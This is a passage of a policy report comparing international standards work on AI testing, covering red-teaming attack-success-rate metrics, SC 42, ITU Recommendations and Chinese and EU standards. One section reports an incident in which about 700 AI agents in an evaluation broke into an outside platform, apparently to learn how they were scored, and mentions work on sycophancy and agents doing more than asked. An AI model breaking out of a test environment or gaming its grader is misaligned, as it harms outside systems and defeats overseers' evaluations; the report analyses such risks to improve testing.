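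Suppose two laboratories use results from the same test, in which 200 prompts are each tried ten times on a chatbot. Of the 2,000 attempts, 60 succeed, and 40 of the prompts work at least once. One laboratory might divide 60 by 2,000 and report an attack success rate of 3%, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Another might divide 40 by 200 and report 20%, the share of prompts that would work for someone willing to try each of them ten times. A regulator who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that one chatbot was almost seven times as vulnerable as another.

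The rate counted by prompt rises with the number of attempts, so a standard also has to fix that number or require laboratories to publish it. Suppose that 20 of the 40 prompts worked once in ten attempts and the other 20 worked twice. A laboratory that made one attempt per prompt would expect a rate of 3%, compared with about 13% for five attempts and the 20% obtained with ten.

The precision of the result also depends on the number of prompts. If the 200 prompts are a random sample of all the attacks that interest the laboratory, a result of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%. With only 50 prompts, the interval would be about 11% to 33%. The Part 8 proposal sets no minimum, so a laboratory could follow the standard with a sample too small to distinguish a fairly safe chatbot from a much weaker one. Requiring laboratories to report the interval would at least reveal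 when this happens.

Finally, two laboratories can report different rates of harm for the same replies if one uses human reviewers and the other a classifier, or if their classifiers differ. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 70 replies, 40 of them harmless, while human reviewers found 50 harmful replies in total. A laboratory that relied on the classifier would therefore report a rate of 7% instead of 5%. To make results comparable, a standard could require laboratories to use the same judge, or to test their judge against human reviewers and publish its errors.

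The laboratories would also need the same definition of a successful attack, the same version and settings of the chatbot, and either the same prompts or a common way of choosing them. Some of this may be too detailed for an international committee, but a short reporting rule could require every laboratory to publish the number of prompts, the attempts per prompt, the number of successful attempts and the number of prompts that worked at least once. Any reader could then calculate both rates. The proposal covers documentation, so such a rule could fit within it even without a minimum number of prompts.

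ISO/IEC 23282 may not fill the gap. Its scope, as SC 42 revised it in Seoul, covers the quality of a system's results and the system's suitability for its function. That scope fits tests of translation accuracy better than tests of how often an attacker gets past the safeguards. If Part 8's drafters leave the metrics to 23282, they will need to check that someone has defined an attack success rate.

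### The Chinese-led guidance on generative AI risks

TS 25568, the Chinese-led project on generative AI risks, covers more than testing. An organisation could use its guidance to decide which risks to examine, then use Part 8 to plan the tests. Singapore's proposal lists TS 25568 among the documents that Part 8 would complement.

The Indian bureau's overview places TS 25568 in WG 3, on trustworthiness, while Part 8 belongs to JWG 2. Because the two projects are in different working groups, they could easily end up with different lists of risks or different meanings for the same term, unless some experts work on both or the groups compare drafts.

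Alibaba Cloud's contribution gives TS 25568 input from a company that develops and sells large models. The most extensive international document on the risks of generative AI has a Chinese leader, while the most extensive one on testing for those risks has a Singaporean proposer who draws on the allied testing network's methods. If each group respected the other's text, testers could use the two documents together and neither side would have to give up its project.

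### Who takes part in the drafting

The AI safety institutes influence Part 8 mainly through their published work. The proposal relies on their joint tests and guides, and Singapore's press release presents the standard as part of a wider programme that includes the country's own safety institute. Neither document shows whether staff from the British, Japanese or American institutes are writing the standard. JWG 2's convenor is British, but this is not evidence that the UK's AI Security Institute takes part, because the committee approves an individual expert for the post, not a government agency.

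Frontier developers are harder to identify among the participants. Singapore's proposal mentions model developers who want standard methods and who describe red teaming in their system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, but it names no company as a supporter. The known editors of the 42119 documents come from a Korean research institute, a testing consultancy and Intel's Indian arm, none of which develops a leading general-purpose model. Experts from the large AI companies may sit in the working groups, but the membership lists are not public.

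Alibaba is therefore unusual in having experts visibly working on the international text of TS 25568. Huawei's part in the testing documents is less clear. SESEC names it as a leader of a Chinese national project on how well companies use AI, but does not connect it with any of the international testing documents.

MLCommons has the most visible role of any outside organisation. SC 42 approved it as a category A liaison in October 2024 and chose five people, none of them from China, to represent the committee at MLCommons. Two were from Luxembourg and one each from Canada, Japan and the United States, with the US appointment provisional.

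According to MLCommons, Parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons also says both documents have reached the publication stage, though ISO/IEC still listed Part 3 as a draft in August 2026. Testers do not have to use benchmarks cited as examples, but the citations make these benchmarks more familiar to companies and auditors looking for one.

The consortium brings experience that few national delegations have. It maintains MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware and software, and AILuminate, which tests chatbots for 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some of its prompts hidden so that developers cannot train on them. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation helped develop AILuminate, so two organisations behind that benchmark also have an interest in Part 8.

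This could bias the standard towards their approach. If the standard defined a good benchmark by AILuminate's features, a Chinese benchmark with a different design would be at a disadvantage even if it worked equally well. Chinese experts can object to such wording in the working group. MLCommons tells its members that "standards are made by those in the room", which is a good reason for Chinese benchmark developers to attend.

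### Shared review of nationally owned projects

The Versailles resolutions are a rare record of how SC 42 members treat each other's proposals. The committee considered six requests to start a ballot on a new project, and five met objections.

| Subject of the proposed project | Country of the proposed editor | Members that objected |
|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States |
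| Removing personal identity from training data | India | United States |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

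The United States objected to the Chinese proposal and to all three Indian ones. The United Kingdom also objected to four proposals, including the Korean template. The two countries opposed so much Indian work that they were probably not trying to stop China in particular. The resolutions contain no reasons for the objections, but doubts about the need for another document would explain them at least as well as rivalry with China.

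The Chinese proposal on describing machine learning models went ahead despite the objections, and by December 2025 SESEC listed it as an approved project under Chinese leadership. China did not object to or abstain on any resolution at the Seoul or Versailles meetings. That may reflect real agreement, or a habit of raising problems privately beforehand. The records also concern whether to start work, so they cannot show how hard delegations later argued over the wording.

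On balance, these are parallel projects with national owners, and the other members review them. ETRI treats Part 2 as a Korean achievement and Singapore promotes Part 8 as its own, much as Beijing counts the projects it leads. National ownership gives an institute a reason to pay for years of drafting, because it will get the credit. But national ownership also produces overlapping documents, and a laboratory may have to read several to design one test.

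The revision of TS 4213 comes closer to joint drafting because a Chinese and an American editor are responsible for the same text. This shows that the committee's rules and the two countries' politics permit such an arrangement. There is no public record of a similar pairing for the newer documents on red teaming, chatbots and generative AI risks. SC 42 could appoint such a pair for Part 8, where the choice between a rate of 3% and one of 20% is still open.

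## What the ITU has produced on AI testing and who takes part

The ITU finished its first documents on testing large AI models while SC 42 was still drafting Part 8. They concern foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots. Recommendation F.748.44, from March 2025, covers benchmarks for these models, and F.748.77, approved in December 2025, gives a general framework for assessing them.

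### What the two Recommendations cover

The ITU's F.748.44 covers the parts of a benchmark: the capabilities to test, the datasets, the method and the tool. It groups what a model should be able to do under six headings and has sections on automated and manual evaluation. An appendix gives examples of benchmark testing.

F.748.77 covers the whole assessment process. *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, an article by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, describes the workflow. Testers first work out what the assessment has to establish. They then prepare a test environment and datasets, test the model, and analyse the results, which they may publish.

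| | F.748.44 | F.748.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Benchmarks | General framework |
| What testers assess | Understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability, robustness | Functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity, real-world applicability |
| Main guidance | Capabilities, datasets, methods and tools | Workflow from requirements to results |

The two lists overlap only partly. F.748.44 breaks down a model's abilities in some detail, while F.748.77 adds security and practical use. A company choosing a model for customer service could use F.748.77 to decide what to examine and F.748.44 to design the benchmark part of the evaluation.

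According to CADE, F.748.77 also sets conditions for assessment tools, which should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models or technologies. A Chinese and a British laboratory could both accept these conditions without giving up their own test questions.

The two laboratories would still have trouble comparing their scores. Each prepares its own datasets under the workflow, and a model may do well on one set and badly on another. The laboratories could also calculate different things under a shared heading such as "reliability". Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, five times each. The model gives the same correct answer every time to 80 questions and the same wrong answer every time to 15, and its answers to the other five vary. A laboratory that measured reliability as consistency would report 95 percent, while one that counted only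 questions answered correctly every time would report 80 percent.

The disclosure conditions would help more than the common headings because they could lead to reports that outsiders can check. Two testers would still need a more detailed agreement before their scores meant the same thing.

### Who wrote the general framework

Four Chinese organisations (CAICT, China Mobile, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhejiang Lab) asked SG21, the multimedia study group, to approve F.748.77. They submitted *Proposed to consent the draft Recommendation ITU-T H.FDM-AC-GEN* (2025) on 23 September 2025, and a revised version followed six days later, a week before the meeting opened.

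The ITU names seven editors but doesn't give their employers: Xiaojia Song, Dandan Huang, Xiaofei Dong, Yuwei Wang, Junlan Feng, Jian Sun and Di Jin. They may well work for the four organisations behind the proposal, but their names alone are poor evidence of that. The field for supporting members in the ITU's entry for the project is also blank.

The ITU's public pages for the project don't identify any Western contributor. Western members could have commented at meetings or during the online review, but outsiders can't check because only ITU members can read the study group's papers. The dates don't rule this out, since the online review lasted long enough for a round of substantive comments.

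The ITU listed SC 42 and an AI standards committee of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, as liaisons for the project. This gave experts in both bodies a way to learn about the draft. The liaison listing is weaker evidence of cooperation than the joint Chinese and American editing of the TS 4213 revision.

CAICT also has an interest in the subject because it runs an AI safety benchmark. A framework that matched its existing practice would save it work and might make its results easier to promote abroad. MLCommons has a similar interest in Part 8. However, the workflow and six dimensions in F.748.77 are general enough to fit most benchmarks, so the text seems to give CAICT little technical advantage. None of the dimensions is obviously political, though a tester could put political content under a broad one such as security.

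### The 2025 workshops in Geneva

In July 2025, the ITU held two workshops on trustworthy AI testing during its AI for Good summit in Geneva. The first covered testing methods and international collaboration. In the second, on 9 July, participants split into groups to discuss next steps. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) summarises both.

The summary compares buying an AI system to buying a car from a dealer who promises that it is fast, safe and cheap to run but won't give any figures. Car buyers expect independent measurements of fuel consumption and stopping distance, while buyers of a chatbot for insurance claims often get only marketing or technical scores for the underlying model, from which they can learn little about the finished product. The workshop discussed a "quality index", a set of indicators suited to a particular use, which would help buyers compare products and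 developers decide when a system is ready to launch.

Another problem was that ISO, the ITU, the OECD, the IEEE and NIST use terms for risk, control and evidence that only partly overlap. Translating between them is slow and can introduce mistakes, which makes test results hard to compare across borders. One proposal was to map the existing terms into a single open glossary and ask the standards bodies to check it. Chinese and Western experts could do this without sharing any sensitive tests.

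Participants also thought that most existing benchmarks concentrated on accuracy or speed and neglected rare safety failures, long-term planning and social influence. Several laboratories had begun deeper safety evaluations, but their protocols were rarely compatible. Models were also updated so often that an annual certificate could soon describe a version customers no longer used. Some groups were trying continuous audits but seldom shared the data.

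The workshop drew on joint testing by Japan and the United Kingdom, which examined whether models' safeguards worked in languages other than English. The exercise showed how different national risk thresholds can complicate a joint test even between allies. China and a Western country would probably face larger differences, at least on political content.

On the second day, one group discussed the skills and resources that countries need. It found large gaps between regions and pointed to unequal access to the models that testers need. A second group wanted common rules for test environments, data and reproducibility, and risk assessments that cover misuse, including cyberattacks and biological threats. The third group discussed institutions and asked for better ways to share information without duplicating other organisations' work.

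The main proposals were to continue the dialogue, with one strand on security testing for frontier models, and to write technical reports on subjects such as test environments and protocols. Participants suggested using an ITU focus group to do preparatory work for standards. At the same summit the ITU launched a database of AI standards from several organisations, including ISO and IEC. It can help testers find documents and notice overlaps, but they still have to choose which method to use.

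These proposals are useful, but most are for further discussion. The participants did not agree on a test protocol or choose a model to try one on.

### Benchmarking and AI agents in 2026

The ITU returned to testing at the next AI for Good summit, where its workshop of 10 July 2026 covered AI benchmarking and "AI-powered testing". Benchmarking measures an AI system, while AI-powered testing uses AI to check something else, such as telecommunications software. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), a report from a regional organisation of mostly former Soviet states, lists three workshop themes: benchmarking and monitoring to catch declining performance, using AI to run a testing process, and using AI to write test scripts automatically.

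The workshop therefore covered only part of the 2025 agenda. Monitoring would address the problem of outdated certificates, but automated test scripts do little to help compare safety results. A telecommunications body has good reasons to study such scripts, since network operators test large amounts of software.

Russian experts from two universities, a telecommunications university in St Petersburg and MGIMO in Moscow, presented a Central Asian "sandbox" for AI benchmarking, which they are developing with RCC. RCC reported mainly on speakers from its own region, so its account is weak evidence of how many Western or Chinese experts took part. The account does show that countries outside the allied testing network want to develop their own capacity to test AI. The chair of SG11 submitted the outcomes to that study group a few days later, according to ITU (2026), but only members can read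 them.

The ITU's other new project is a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which it announced on 9 July 2026. An AI agent may book a service or make a payment for its user, so other systems need to verify whom it represents and whether it has permission. They also need some evidence that it will behave as expected.

The ITU gave the group six tasks, including a plan for coordinating standards work (ITU, 2026). The task closest to evaluation is to develop "security criteria and benchmarks for the continuous assessment of AI agents". The group also has to define common terms, as participants in the 2025 workshops had wanted. The announcement does not mention those workshops, but the new group could carry out some of their proposals.

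Like other focus groups, this one is open to non-members, which could bring in safety researchers and small companies that would not normally attend a study group. It reports to SG17, the security study group, and its chairs are Amir Banifatemi and Debora Comparin, who works for the French company Thales. The ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and the second for Geneva in January 2027.

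An earlier focus group, on AI for health, produced a benchmarking framework with 36 documents. In 2023, the ITU, the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched a joint initiative to continue the work, targeting 12 to 18 countries in its first phase. A focus group's work can therefore continue after its reports, but it helps to have a body like the WHO that already works with health ministries, and the group on agents has no obvious equivalent.

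### The September 2026 workshop on agent security

SG17 held a workshop on the security of AI agents in September 2026. One starting point for ITU's programme was an incident two months earlier, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

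The incident is a good subject for testing standards because the test itself became dangerous. A standard for evaluating agents could require testers to isolate the agents from outside systems, protect the scoring code and watch for communication between agents that are supposed to work separately. Chinese and Western laboratories need these precautions equally, and they can explain them while revealing little about their models.

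The workshop had four sessions, and Chinese organisations supplied most of the speakers.

| Session | Moderator's organisation | Speakers' organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and routes of attack | Soonchunhyang University, South Korea | Tsinghua University |
| Security mechanisms | vivo | Fudan University, ZTE, China Unicom, Fangcun AI |
| Evaluation and verification | CAICT | CAICT, Alibaba, Neo Research, China Automotive Engineering Research Institute |
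| Experience of frontier developers | Thales, France | Alibaba, vivo, MiniMax, Singapore AI Safety Hub |

At least ten of the 13 listed speakers came from Chinese organisations. China's industry ministry and Chongqing's municipal industry commission were scheduled to give opening remarks, and a vice president of CAICT was master of ceremonies. The moderators were more mixed, with two from China, one from South Korea and one from France.

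The topics would have been familiar to Western safety researchers. CAICT's speaker was to discuss how to assess obsequiousness, usually called sycophancy in English-language research, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Clement Neo of Neo Research had a talk on "overeagerness", when an agent does more than its user wanted. A speaker from Alibaba proposed moving from specifications for a model to specifications for the whole system. This matters for agents because a model that seems safe in conversation may do damage once it can use other software.

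Participants in the evaluation session also considered what evidence a company should demand from its suppliers before connecting an agent to its systems. A standard could make this evidence easier to require in a contract, because the buyer would ask for a named set of tests and records. The supplier would then not have to prepare a different report for every customer.

The last session was supposed to ask leading developers of frontier models which security requirements were practical. Its questions were how much capability a developer loses by making an agent more secure, where assurance fails at large scale, and which requirements nobody can yet meet. But the only companies listed were Alibaba, vivo and MiniMax, all Chinese. The fourth speaker, Ze Shen Chin, was a researcher with affiliations in Singapore and Oxford. His proposed subject was what common identity protocols for agents can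 and cannot do, possibly with the OpenAI incident as an example.

No speaker from OpenAI or Hugging Face appeared on the programme, so SG17 could discuss the public findings but not question the companies involved. It also risked hearing about the costs of security only from developers in one country. A requirement that Alibaba finds easy may be expensive for a company with a different product, or vice versa.

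The programme gives no reason for the American companies' absence. They may have declined, had trouble travelling, or not been invited. One workshop in which Chinese officials and institutes played such a large part is not enough to show that American companies have left ITU work on AI, but it is a clear example of the imbalance that worries the ITU's critics.

### The dispute over the quality of ITU work

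F.748.77 supports part of Sheehan and Feldgoise's criticism that the ITU lets weak or political proposals through and has lost some major American companies. Four Chinese organisations proposed it, and it went forward as a text of international standing with no publicly named Western supporter. Outsiders cannot see whether anyone tested its methods or argued about the wording.

The text itself is less alarming. A Western standards committee might give similar advice on reproducibility, disclosure and diverse datasets, and the text's main weakness is that it is too general. Its Chinese authorship alone is not enough to call it political. That would require evidence that its sponsors had written in a Chinese rule, or that a government was using it to put foreign models at a disadvantage.

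Chinese participation in the ITU is large. China's industry ministry, MIIT, reports in *中国代表团在国际电联2026年全权代表大会期间举行招待会* (2026) that the ITU has more than 150 Chinese member organisations and that nearly 1,000 Chinese experts attend its meetings and events each year. The ITU says it has over 1,000 members besides its member states, so about one in seven would be Chinese. These figures cover all the ITU's work, including radio and development, so they can't be used to estimate China's share of the experts on AI testing.

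Some critics worry more about the ITU's mandate than about the quality of individual documents. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) supports ITU studies on AI if they stay within its technical remit and don't duplicate work elsewhere. Testing foundation models is a difficult case under these conditions because telecommunications companies use the models, but a general method for assessing them overlaps with SC 42's work. The society, a member of the ITU's standardization sector, prefers the procedures of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can take part and read the results without paying.

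A more political criticism comes from CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, by Fiona Alexander, a former US telecommunications official, and Kevin Farmer. They expected authoritarian countries to push for a larger ITU role in AI and for new treaty negotiations on global AI rules. Their main precedent is a 2012 conference in Dubai, where the United States, European governments and others refused treaty changes that would have extended the ITU's authority over the internet. A government that fears such a treaty may also be reluctant to help with a voluntary testing method, even though the two are very different.

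The ITU's answer is that it is inclusive. Seizo Onoe, who directs its standardization bureau, wrote in the foreword to the 2025 summit report that "all participants' voices are heard" and that every step requires consensus. The ITU can reasonably point out that it includes countries that have no seat in the allied testing network. Its new focus group also admits experts who are not members.

This is a good answer to the charge that the ITU excludes people, but it does not address the problem of people choosing not to take part. If the engineers who build the leading American models stay away, the remaining participants can reach consensus and still miss problems those engineers would have noticed. The Internet Society expected governments to discuss stronger industry participation in 2026. More Western participation would also be the most direct remedy for Chinese dominance of particular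 texts.

### American and Chinese positions before Doha

Governments had a chance to change the ITU's role at its Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference is the ITU's highest decision-making body and meets every four years. Only member states can vote, but companies and other organisations may observe.

ITU's main text on AI was Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). The United States helped to create it by proposing a draft with Canada, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), which delegates combined with a European text. Two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States proposed a separate resolution for the standardization sector in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies*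 (2024). The sector's assembly in New Delhi then adopted ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) under almost the same title. The titles of both resolutions tie AI work to telecommunications and information technology, which allows a fairly broad range of subjects.

By 2026 the United States wanted a narrower role for the ITU. It proposed amending Resolution 214 in Addendum 10 to its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), which the ITU posted on 25 October. According to *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a critical article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski on CircleID, the amendment would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics.

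The proposed prohibition could have affected testing. Many evaluation standards have both technical and regulatory uses, so the two would be hard to separate. A study group might still have been able to explain how to run a benchmark, but its members could have disagreed about whether a method designed for regulators counted as support for regulation.

The proposal fitted the administration's wider policy. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms,'* (2026) reports that he was more open to working with other countries on cyberattacks, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Cooperation on any of these needs technical methods, but he had no final plan for where it should take place.

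American policy was partly supportive of the ITU. Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) reported that Arielle Roth, who heads the US telecommunications agency, opposed any move to make the ITU an internet regulator but supported the re-election of its American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives (2026) in April states that engagement at the ITU is in the American interest, including on AI. Its sponsors wanted the United States to lead in the organisation, while the administration's proposal would have limited the organisation's role.

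China submitted a joint proposal on Resolution 214 with India and Viet Nam. Australia and the African, Arab and European regional groups each submitted one too. Rutkowski describes all five as modest compared with the American proposal. India and China are often rivals, so their joint proposal is harder to dismiss as Beijing's project.

China has found partners for work on AI safety before. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector to ensure Artificial Intelligence*, from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional organisation, lists a common APT proposal for an ITU resolution on safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications. A China Telecom expert led work on the proposal, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Alexander and Farmer had urged the United States to build such coalitions, and warned that it would lose influence if it simply rejected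 certain phrases.

In Doha, Chinese officials presented their country as a supporter of the UN system. Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry, said China had supported 14 ITU projects for developing countries, in areas including AI. China's ambassador to Qatar called for all countries to have an equal voice in shaping the digital future. The officials said little about testing in these statements, but they offered developing countries money and status in an organisation where each state has a vote.

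### What the conference decided

Both governments got the election results they wanted. Bogdan-Martin had no opponent and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. China kept its seat on the 48-member ITU Council for 2027 to 2030, and Xinhua reported that it would use the new term to promote an open and inclusive "ecosystem" for standards. Neither result gives a government control over a study group's technical work.

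Delegates also agreed that AI is a priority. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) mentions secure and interoperable uses of AI, support for international standards and best practices that make information and communication technologies more efficient and resilient, and help for developing countries to build skills. None of this commits the ITU to a particular testing method, but it gives the study groups a reason to continue their work.

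The agreed priority contains no promise of work on AI ethics or regulation. This could reflect American pressure or the brevity of a public summary. The reference to standards suggests that governments did not try to end the ITU's technical work on AI. That work was already growing. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the secretary-general sent to the Council before the conference, mentions a request for additional funding.

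CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. Only authorised ITU users can read the provisional Final Acts, and the public summaries do not show whether delegates accepted any of the American changes to Resolution 214, including the ban on work that supports regulation. That wording matters more to SG17 and SG21 than the general priority, because it could determine whether they may write tests for regulators as well as for companies.

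## Whether agreed standards change how models are tested

ISO, IEC and ITU standards are voluntary when published. A standard reaches testing laboratories when an organisation with influence over them adopts it, such as a national standards body, a legislature, a large customer or a certifier. In AI, these organisations have adopted international standards on vocabulary and management more readily than those on testing.

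### How a voluntary standard reaches testers

A national standards body usually begins by republishing the international standard. ISO and IEC recognise two grades of adoption. An identical adoption keeps the technical content and structure of the original, apart from minor editorial changes. A modified adoption contains technical differences that the national body has marked and explained. A national standard that departs further, or leaves its changes unexplained, is classed as "not equivalent" and does not count as an adoption, even if it borrows heavily from the original.

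The grade affects how easily readers abroad can interpret a result. If an Indian laboratory follows India's identical edition of TS 4213, a reader in London can check the report against the ISO/IEC original. With a modified edition, the reader also needs the list of differences. A standard that is not equivalent is a separate method, and the reader may have to study it in another language.

A standard remains voluntary after adoption, but a legislature can make compliance compulsory or accept it as evidence that a company has met a legal duty. A buyer can write the standard into a contract, as a hospital might when it orders a diagnostic system. A certifier can audit a company against the standard and issue a certificate that customers recognise. Singapore already has an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation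 of generative AI testing* lists the programme among the national efforts that fit with Singapore's Part 8 proposal.

Certification depends on requirements that an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001 has them, while ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, offers only guidance.

### The World Trade Organization rule

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments another reason to use international standards. Article 2.4 requires them to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, including those nearly complete. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security or the protection of health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. Standards bodies that accept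 the agreement's code of practice make a similar commitment for voluntary national standards.

Governments have lost cases under this rule. The European Union once allowed companies to sell only one European species as preserved sardines, while the international food standard let them sell others under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU.

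A similar case about AI testing would be harder to win. The agreement covers goods, and an online chatbot probably counts as a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are looser. A government could also plead national security. The sardine standard was specific enough for a regulation to contradict it, but most of the AI testing texts are not. If SC 42 publishes Part 8 without a minimum number of prompts or a pass mark, China could require 2,000 questions and a 90 percent pass rate, the EU could require something else, and both could say they had based their rules on the international text.

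### What China has taken from SC 42

By July 2025, China's mirror committee had adopted two SC 42 standards that SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) describes as key, one on AI terminology and one on AI management systems. The management standard is ISO/IEC 42001, so auditors in China and Europe can work from the same requirements. The working group responsible planned to prioritize further adoptions and make Chinese and international standards more compatible.

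The group also wanted to turn Chinese standards into international ones, and the full committee intended to promote its AI benchmarks abroad. Chinese and foreign testing could therefore become more alike through other countries accepting Chinese methods. Singapore is attempting something similar with Part 8.

Two adoptions are few for a programme of this size. According to SESEC, China's plan contained 344 AI standards by December 2025, 136 of them national and the rest sector-specific. In August 2026, an industry vice minister said that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (People's Daily Online, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). Neither of the two adopted texts explains how to test a model.

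Chinese drafters more often borrow from an international standard without adopting it. GB/T 46347-2025, a national standard on assessing how well organisations manage AI risks, came out in October 2025 and draws on ISO/IEC 23894 to describe the risk management process. The drafters added their own model, with risk grades, a list of risk elements, requirements for an organisation's capabilities and a way to calculate a product's level. SESEC classes the standard as neither an adoption nor a modification of ISO/IEC 23894.

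This may be because ISO/IEC 23894 produces no score, and a customer comparing suppliers may want one. But a European assessor who knew only the ISO/IEC text could not tell what a Chinese grade meant.

The planned national standard on generative AI risks, which Alibaba Cloud experts are basing on TS 25568, is also likely to depart too far from its source to count as an adoption. The Chinese working group wanted to keep the national project aligned with the international one, so the drafters will probably continue to follow both. The common framework should help readers match the sections of the two documents, but they will not be able to assume that a company that follows one has done what the other recommends.

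### China's evaluation standards for large models

China's main standards for evaluating large models are the GB/T 45288 series. Part 1 covers general requirements, Part 2 metrics and test methods, and Part 3 the maturity of a provider's services. The cover of Part 2, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), gives 28 February 2025 as the date of both publication and entry into force. SESEC wrongly dates the series' publication to 29 December 2025, though its own July report counts three large-model standards as already published.

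With the correct date, the series looks less like a rejection of international work, because in February neither SC 42 nor the ITU had a finished method for testing large language models that China could have adopted. SC 42 did not register Part 8 until September 2025, and the ITU's first Recommendation on benchmarks for foundation models dates from March. Chinese regulators and companies wanted a method sooner than the committees could supply one.

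More than 70 organisations drafted Part 2, including CESI, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Tencent and the Chinese arm of Siemens. SESEC reports that Siemens was the only foreign company involved in Parts 1 and 2. Part 2 cites only Chinese standards, but it probably has a personal link to SC 42, because the list of drafters includes a Meng Lingzhong, apparently the expert who co-edits the revision of TS 4213 with an American.

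That may help explain why some of the statistics are familiar. Part 2 defines accuracy, precision and recall in the usual way and warns, as TS 4213 does, that accuracy is unreliable when one class is much larger than another. Its treatment of the F1 score is less clear. The heading reads "micro-F1", which is calculated from the combined counts for all classes, but the formula underneath is the ordinary one for a single positive class.

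The classifier in the earlier example caught 30 of 50 harmful replies. A tester who followed the Chinese formula would report 50 percent for it, which agrees with TS 4213's definition for two classes. A tester who followed the heading and added up the counts for both classes would report 94 percent.

Part 2 has already influenced other Chinese documents. A 2025 guide to evaluating language models, *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南*, is meant to help financial institutions in Chengdu and Chongqing choose a model. Part 2 is the only standard that readers must use alongside it. The guide appeared less than a year after Part 2, but it does not show how many banks have tested a model this way.

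The series carries more weight because, according to SESEC, it supports China's rules on synthetic media and generative AI. CESI presents it as the first national framework for evaluating large models. It also fits the "closed loop" with domestic testing methods that Yang Lei of CESI described in December 2025. Large-model evaluation was already one of five national priorities for AI standards work in July 2025, according to SESEC's report on the coordinating group's meeting.

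### A Chinese safety test with a pass mark

A separate national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers the safety of generative AI services (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and helps officials with the filing and registration of services that could influence public opinion. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard. Its reference list contains no ISO/IEC text.

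A provider has to consider 31 types of risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, and the others include commercial violations and harm to people's rights. An appendix gives reference methods for testing for them. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. It draws at least 1,000 questions for tests in which people check the answers, and at least 1,000 for tests with automatic checks. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

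The provider also tests whether the model refuses the right questions, using at least 300 from each of two banks. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions from the bank of unacceptable requests, and no more than 5 percent from the bank of questions it ought to answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss them.

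The Part 8 proposal leaves out this kind of detail, which gives testers and officials a clear procedure. But the content is so closely tied to Chinese law that other countries would probably accept only the structure. Western testers also worry about discrimination and privacy, but they would not count incitement to overthrow the socialist system as a safety failure. They would also find no separate category for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

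Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete hard and release models quickly. Even so, a company that must register its service has a much stronger reason to follow GB/T 45654 than to follow any voluntary SC 42 document.

### European standards for the AI Act

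Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, if the provider of a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Article 40 asks participants in this work to take account of international AI standards that are consistent with the EU's values, fundamental rights and interests.

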